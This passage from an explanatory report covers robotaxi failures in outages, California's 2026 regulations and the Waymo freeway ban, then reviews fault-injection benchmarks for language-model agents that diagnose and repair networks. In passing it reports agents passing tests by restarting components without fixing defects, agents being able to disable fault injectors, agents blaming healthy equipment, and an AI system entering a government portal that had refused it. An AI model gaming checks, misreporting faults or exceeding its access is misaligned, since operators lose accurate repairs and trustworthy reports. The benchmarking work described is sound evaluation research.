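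If this account is right, Wuhan was a more severe case of the same weakness, because no help could reach the cars and hiring more remote staff would have made no difference. In San Francisco, cars waited because help was slow, and most of them eventually drove on. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. China had meanwhile suspended new permits for driverless cars, and San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that it had lifted the suspension.

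### What regulators did in 2026

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use California's roads, adopted new rules in April. They require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to report when their cars become immobilized, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When local officials close off an area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The 30-second rule addresses the hotline's failure. The two-minute rule would have helped less near Grant Avenue, because the cars there couldn't move.

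The rules still measure readiness for ordinary cars mainly by distance, with 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. They also require a written safety case covering the company's operations, and they let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, which matters most for overload.

The California Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly on emergency planning. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but has no section on emergency plans. A month earlier, the commission's staff had allowed Waymo to expand into more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars might block its trolleys, as they had blocked transit in San Francisco. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rules that objection outside the scope of the review, though staff first asked Waymo how it protects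 riders during major disruptions.

Senator Cortese's office announced that SB 1246, a state bill on remote staff and emergency response, had passed to the governor (*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). The bill would require one remote assistant or driver for every five taxis, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio in March, but it had told Senator Edward Markey in a February letter that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, so the bill would require more than eight times as many people per car.

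Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to an earlier version, which set a ratio of one person to three cars, because the ratio was unrelated to how often cars request help. The objection has some merit. If each request takes half a minute, clearing 40 requests a minute takes 20 people, or one for every 40 cars in the illustrative fleet. One for every five cars would mean 160 people, about seven of them busy on a normal day. They could easily handle the blackout, but so could 30 people, or 20 people if the cars sent fewer requests. A rule that limited waiting times when the whole fleet needs help would address the danger more directly and let companies choose how to comply.

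### The freeway ban and the crash record

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. The company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

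These incidents differ from the blackout because the cars misjudged the road. But three cars with the same software made the same mistake in the same place, so they count as roughly one failure. Waymo had paused its freeway service in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction. The DMV said that the mistake had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The recurrence is a reason to want evidence, such as results from a fleet-scale drill, before assuming that the blackout repairs work.

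Waymo's cars nevertheless have a very good crash record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, replacing these cars with human drivers would lead to many more injuries, which probably matter more than the delays of one December evening.

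However, a count of crashes doesn't include a patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance, and it provides little evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same 270 million miles, so the fleet can have prevented roughly three deaths at most so far. If hundreds of stopped cars kept fire engines from burning buildings after an earthquake, that many people could die in an afternoon. Koopman's question about what the cars would do in an earthquake still has no public answer.

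## Language-model agents that operate networks: tests by injected faults

When a network fails in a way its automation can't handle, engineers read the alarms, work out what broke and repair it. Telecom and cloud companies have started to give some of this work to language-model agents. The agent's language model picks a step, such as searching a log, reads the result and picks the next step, until it has a diagnosis. If the operator allows it, the agent then restarts equipment or changes the configuration. Like Aurora, the agent is a learned controller in a closed loop, but it is much slower.

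A language model has learned from manuals, code and incident reports, so it may be able to reason about a failure that a particular network has never had. Severe failures are too rare to wait for, so testers check this by causing failures on purpose.

### How much authority agents have

Telecom operators mostly use agents as advisers that analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, but operators hope eventually to let them act without human approval (Pearce, 2026, *Autonomous networks are one thing*). Pearce adds that recent incidents have drawn attention to the risks, including one in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal that had denied its first request. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Meta also use language models to assist their network engineers.

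Agents may have more authority in enterprise networks. According to research by Cisco and the analyst firm Omdia, described by Daws (2026) in *Cisco*, agents are taking direct administrative control there. Cisco sells network equipment and automation, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Elisa, a Finnish telecom operator, says that AI automation has cut its network incidents by over 80 per cent (Tomás, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*, 2026). "AI automation" can include much besides language-model agents, and a count of incidents is weak evidence about severe ones.

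Suppose an operator has 1,000 incidents in a year. Customers lose 100 hours of service in each of 998 minor incidents and 500,000 hours in each of two severe ones. If automation prevents 818 of the minor incidents and neither of the severe ones, the number of incidents falls by 82 per cent, but the hours lost fall by only 7 per cent. If severe incidents also double to four, perhaps because staff who seldom handle small faults are out of practice, the number of incidents still falls by 82 per cent, but the hours lost rise by 83 per cent. The operator couldn't easily detect the doubling, because chance alone would produce four or more severe incidents in about one year in seven even if the average stayed at two a year.

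### How a fault-injection test works

A tester first builds a working copy of a system. In *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), the copy is a small computer network on one workstation. Each router or computer is an isolated software container that runs real routing software or ordinary Linux, so a wrong setting has the same effect as it would on physical equipment.

The tester then breaks the copy in a known way. In one scenario, a program changes a computer's netmask, the setting that determines which addresses the computer treats as local. The computer has the address 1.0.0.5 and reaches other networks through a gateway at 1.0.0.1. The correct netmask makes every address that starts with 1 local, but the wrong one covers only 1.0.0.4 to 1.0.0.7, so the computer can no longer reach its gateway. A second program checks that the fault has taken effect.

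The agent then receives a user's complaint and a map of the network, but no configuration files. It has 22 tools for testing connections, reading routing tables and running commands, and it must answer within 20 turns.

Finally, the tester scores the diagnosis and the repair. The diagnosis should name the right device and cause. To score the repair, some testers only ask another language model whether it would work, while others let the agent apply it and then measure whether the system recovers. The best tests also count side effects, meaning anything that worked before the repair but not after it.

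### ITBench, AIOpsLab and SREGym

ITBench and AIOpsLab, both from 2025, were early tests of this kind on live copies of online services. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes their weaknesses. Most scenarios put a single fault into an otherwise quiet system. The fault-injection programs ran where an agent could find and disable them. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, an agent could pass by repeatedly restarting components, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

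Clark and colleagues built SREGym to fix these problems. It has 90 scenarios, of which 34 come from the two older benchmarks and 13 involve new kinds of failure, such as disk errors, several faults at once and metastable failures. It can also add background noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. The table shows how often an agent diagnosed and repaired the failure in the same run.

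| Agent and model | Older scenarios | New kinds of failure | New kinds, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% | 48.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 10.3% | 12.8% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. The drop on new kinds of failure is large for every agent, but its exact size is uncertain because three runs of 13 scenarios give only 39 results per cell. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 without noise and 19 of 39 with it. Irrelevant disturbances should hardly make a failure easier to diagnose, so much of that difference is probably chance.

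The metastable scenarios most closely resemble a severe event. In one, the tester gives a hotel-booking service a very short timeout and up to 30 retries per request, sends it 3,000 requests a second, and briefly overloads its processors. The retries then keep the service overloaded, as in the model of Farahbakhsh and colleagues. The agents usually found the bad retry settings, but none identified both interacting parts in any metastable scenario.

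Between 22 and 62 per cent of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in recovery, depending on the agent and the noise, compared with 68 to 89 per cent of runs with a correct one. In the runs that recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, the agent recognized a symptom and applied a familiar remedy, or kept trying until something worked. Trial and error is fairly safe on a copy of a network, but on a real network in an emergency each failed attempt can do further damage.

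### Tests on computer networks

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) introduced NIKA, a collection of 640 network incidents. Structured procedures seemed to help agents on these tests. *SADE* (2026) describes an agent with written playbooks for different families of faults. It scored 0.77 out of 1 for finding root causes, while a plain agent scored 0.40.

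However, every NIKA incident contains a real fault. Tseng and colleagues added 72 scenarios in which the network is healthy and the complaint is wrong. SADE reported a fault in 24 per cent of the runs it answered, compared with 11 per cent for Claude Code, which used the same model without the playbooks. The agents usually disproved the complaint but then kept looking until they found something odd but harmless to blame. The playbooks gave SADE more places to look.

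When the researchers removed all names and addresses from the complaints, the agents reported nonexistent faults much more often, in 47 per cent of answered runs. Claude Code, which had been the most reliable, gave no answer in about half its runs and reported nonexistent faults in 74 per cent of the rest. During a regional outage, many complaints will come from frightened or confused customers who can't name a device, and some of the equipment they blame will be healthy. An agent allowed to make its own repairs could then add new faults.

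When a real fault was present and the complaint was accurate, the three agents scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1. Telecom networks are harder to diagnose. Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the equipment maker Huawei, built *CTBench* from real maintenance cases. It has 126 diagnosis tasks, some with several faults. When the agent issues a command, the test replays a real device's recorded response. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, got 47.6 per cent of the tasks exactly right, while human experts got 81 per cent and took 40 to 60 minutes per task.

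In 19 tasks, the most direct diagnostic command was unavailable, so the agent had to infer the fault from other readings. Codex solved 7 of these tasks, but 14 when the researchers made the command available. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 14 with or without it, although it did worse than Codex across all 126 tasks. In severe events, damage to the network often cuts engineers off from the devices they most want to examine, so a tester should choose an agent partly by how well it does on tasks like these.

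Codex got 60 tasks right, but in 47 of them it had not collected all the evidence on the experts' list. The list may be too strict, because it accepts only one way of reaching each answer. Still, an engineer who has to approve a drastic repair will want to know that the agent has ruled out other causes.

### Repairs that break something else

A repair can restore one connection and cut another. Protogeros and colleagues measure this with Cornetto, a set of 231 broken configurations for networks of 20 to 754 devices, with up to eight faults at once. For each healthy network, a program lists the requirements it meets, such as "traffic from router A can reach this address". After a repair, a simulator checks the whole list again. The two scores are

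$$\text{fix score} = \frac{F}{F+U+N}, \qquad \text{regression} = \frac{N}{F+U+N},$$

where *F* is the number of violated requirements that the repair restored, *U* the number it left violated, and *N* the number it newly broke. A repair that restores 60 of 100 violated requirements but breaks 25 others has a fix score of 48 per cent and a regression of 20 per cent.

Protogeros and colleagues tested nine models that had to give their whole answer at once, and the best fully repaired only 25 per cent of the networks. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues let models work in steps, reading only the files they needed. Four models improved on both measures, though the strongest of the four was GPT-5 mini, a small model for its time.

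The researchers then let GPT-5 mini check its unfinished repairs in the simulator. Regression fell from 4.4 to 1.3 per cent, but the fix score also fell, from 45 to 41 per cent, apparently because the model edited more cautiously. When it received all the files at the start, the fix score rose to 49 per cent and regression did not increase. An operator might accept fewer completed repairs in return for less new damage, especially in an emergency.

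The drop in regression may be smaller on a real network because the same simulator was used to check the repairs and to evaluate them, as with Malik's safety shield for power grids. Asadli and colleagues acknowledge that such simulators can model real networks inaccurately.

Cornetto's designers chose its combinations so that every pair of its 27 fault types occurs together at least once. A few hundred scenarios can easily cover the 351 pairs. But there are also 2,925 possible sets of three, and each can occur at a huge number of places in a network. Testing every pair is a sensible start, but it leaves most combinations untested.

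### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps an online service running while faults arrive faster and faster, whereas most benchmarks give the agent one incident and end the test when it answers. Each run has about 60 faults in an hour, with six active at a time on average and 10 or 11 at the peak. The faults come from a catalogue of 700 for three demonstration services. The agent starts work every two minutes, receives the full history of alerts and has to work out which belong together.

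For each fault, let *a* be 1 if the agent linked an alert to the right incident, *b* be 1 if it found the cause, and *c* be 1 if it repaired the fault in time, and let each be 0 otherwise. The fault then earns

$$\frac{a + ab + abc}{3},$$

and the final score is the average over all faults, times 100. An attempt at a forbidden action, such as reading protected passwords, would halve it, but no agent made one.

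The best of ten methods scored 41.3. It grouped the alerts with hand-written rules and diagnosed them with a language model. A runbook came second with 33.5. It used no language model and ran a fixed action for each type of alert. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults. Most points came from grouping alerts, and one agent scored 25.6 without repairing any faults.

Tian and colleagues also ran one of the agents, a plain one with Kimi K2.5, under lighter loads:

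| Faults per run | Linked to alerts | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 18.3% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 0.6% | 25.4 |

By the end of the full runs, this agent was filing about nine times as many reports per session as at the start, but it was taking hardly any more action. A test with one fault at a time would not have shown this.

Another likely cause of the collapse in repairs is that the full runs put a time limit on each one. The test removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counted only if it came before then. In the light runs, every fault stayed until the end. Among the methods that repaired anything, the median successful repair took about seven minutes or longer, so many faults may have disappeared before any agent could have fixed them. Nobody has measured what a skilled human team would achieve on the same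 schedule, and, as with the power-grid opponent, a low score is hard to interpret without knowing the best achievable score.

The side effects are also hard to measure. With one agent, users had 50 per cent more errors and delays than in a run where nobody intervened. But with an agent that took no action, they had 7 per cent fewer than in that run, so at least some of these differences are noise.

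Tian and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to keep costs down, and say that neither is the most capable model available. The two models' scores, like the others in this section, are a poor guide to what the strongest models of December 2026 can do, but they are better evidence of which tasks are hard.

### What the method can miss

Testers can inject only faults that somebody has thought of. They can easily recombine those faults. For example, SREGym's 47 basic faults can be applied to its services in 3,623 ways, even before any two are combined. But recombination can't produce a kind of fault that isn't on the list. Tian and colleagues matched their mix of faults to one cloud provider's serious incidents in 2020 and 2021, so that mix would also leave out a new kind of failure.

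Even a fault that the tester has thought of may not affect the agent. In SRE-Marathon, the faults hit the demonstration service, while the agent reaches its language model through a separate connection. A real outage can cut that connection. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 disrupted OpenAI and Anthropic, so an agent that relied on either might have stopped working when its operator needed it. Testers could check how an agent handles such a failure by disconnecting its model halfway through a run.

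Public scenarios can also enter a model's training data. An agent may then remember the answer to a scenario but do much worse on an unfamiliar fault. Tseng and colleagues have published all their scenarios and the records of every run, which helps other researchers but makes this problem more likely. Tian and colleagues wrote new code faults for their public demonstration services, which they say reduces the risk without removing it. Cornetto can generate new scenarios, so a tester could keep some private.

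An agent can also succeed in one run and fail in the next. *NetAgentBench* (2026) uses a test network that always responds the same way, so any difference between runs comes from the agent. When Tseng and colleagues repeated their tests three times, the score varied by at least half the scale in 8 per cent of agent-scenario combinations.

An average success rate of 60 per cent can therefore mean that the agent always solves the same 60 per cent of scenarios, or that it has a 60 per cent chance of solving each one. In the first case, an operator can learn which faults to entrust to it. In the second, the agent would solve a given fault three times in a row only 22 per cent of the time, and a successful rehearsal would be weak evidence that it would solve the same fault in a real emergency.

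An agent's score also depends on which faults are injected. Tian and colleagues ran one agent on the same service with three different random fault schedules, and it scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3. Small differences between methods on a single schedule are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of large outages in November 2026 offers a check on how realistic these tests are. Nandlall (2026), in *Eight outages in six days*, counted eight. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, describes several of them:

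| System | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Exchange Online | 450 million users without email for nearly a day | Two separate software bugs |
| Federal Aviation Administration | More than 12,000 cancelled flights | A problem with a router in Arkansas |
| United Airlines | Pilots' applications down for 30 minutes, fewer than 150 flights affected | A technical issue |
| National Security Agency | Disruption to an internal network for classified information | An unspecified technical problem |

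One of Microsoft's bugs had gone undetected for three months, and the other appeared the day before the outage. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said officials had ruled out cyberattacks and believe the outages happened because companies are patching security flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models have recently found thousands of such flaws, and administrators have less time to prepare each patch.

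None of these accounts identifies an AI agent operating a network as the cause. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier *Business Insider* report, from March 2026, that Amazon had tightened its controls on code after several outages, including one caused by AI. They present it as an example of the risks of AI-written code, which differ from the risks of an agent in charge of a running system.

The benchmarks reproduce some features of the November outages. Many of SRE-Marathon's faults arrive as plausible code changes that have passed the usual tests, much as a faulty patch would. But its designers accept a new code or configuration fault only if it causes visible trouble by itself within five minutes. A bug like Microsoft's first one, which nobody noticed for three months, would probably fail that check. Testers could plant a dormant bug and inject a second fault later. SREGym already does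 something similar in its metastable scenarios, where a bad setting does little harm until a brief overload.

The scoring would also need to change. SRE-Marathon gives an agent full credit for undoing a faulty change, whether or not the change was useful. If the change was a security patch, undoing it restores the service but brings back the flaw that the patch fixed. An agent that removed such a patch across a whole network during an outage could get a perfect repair score while leaving every machine open to attack.
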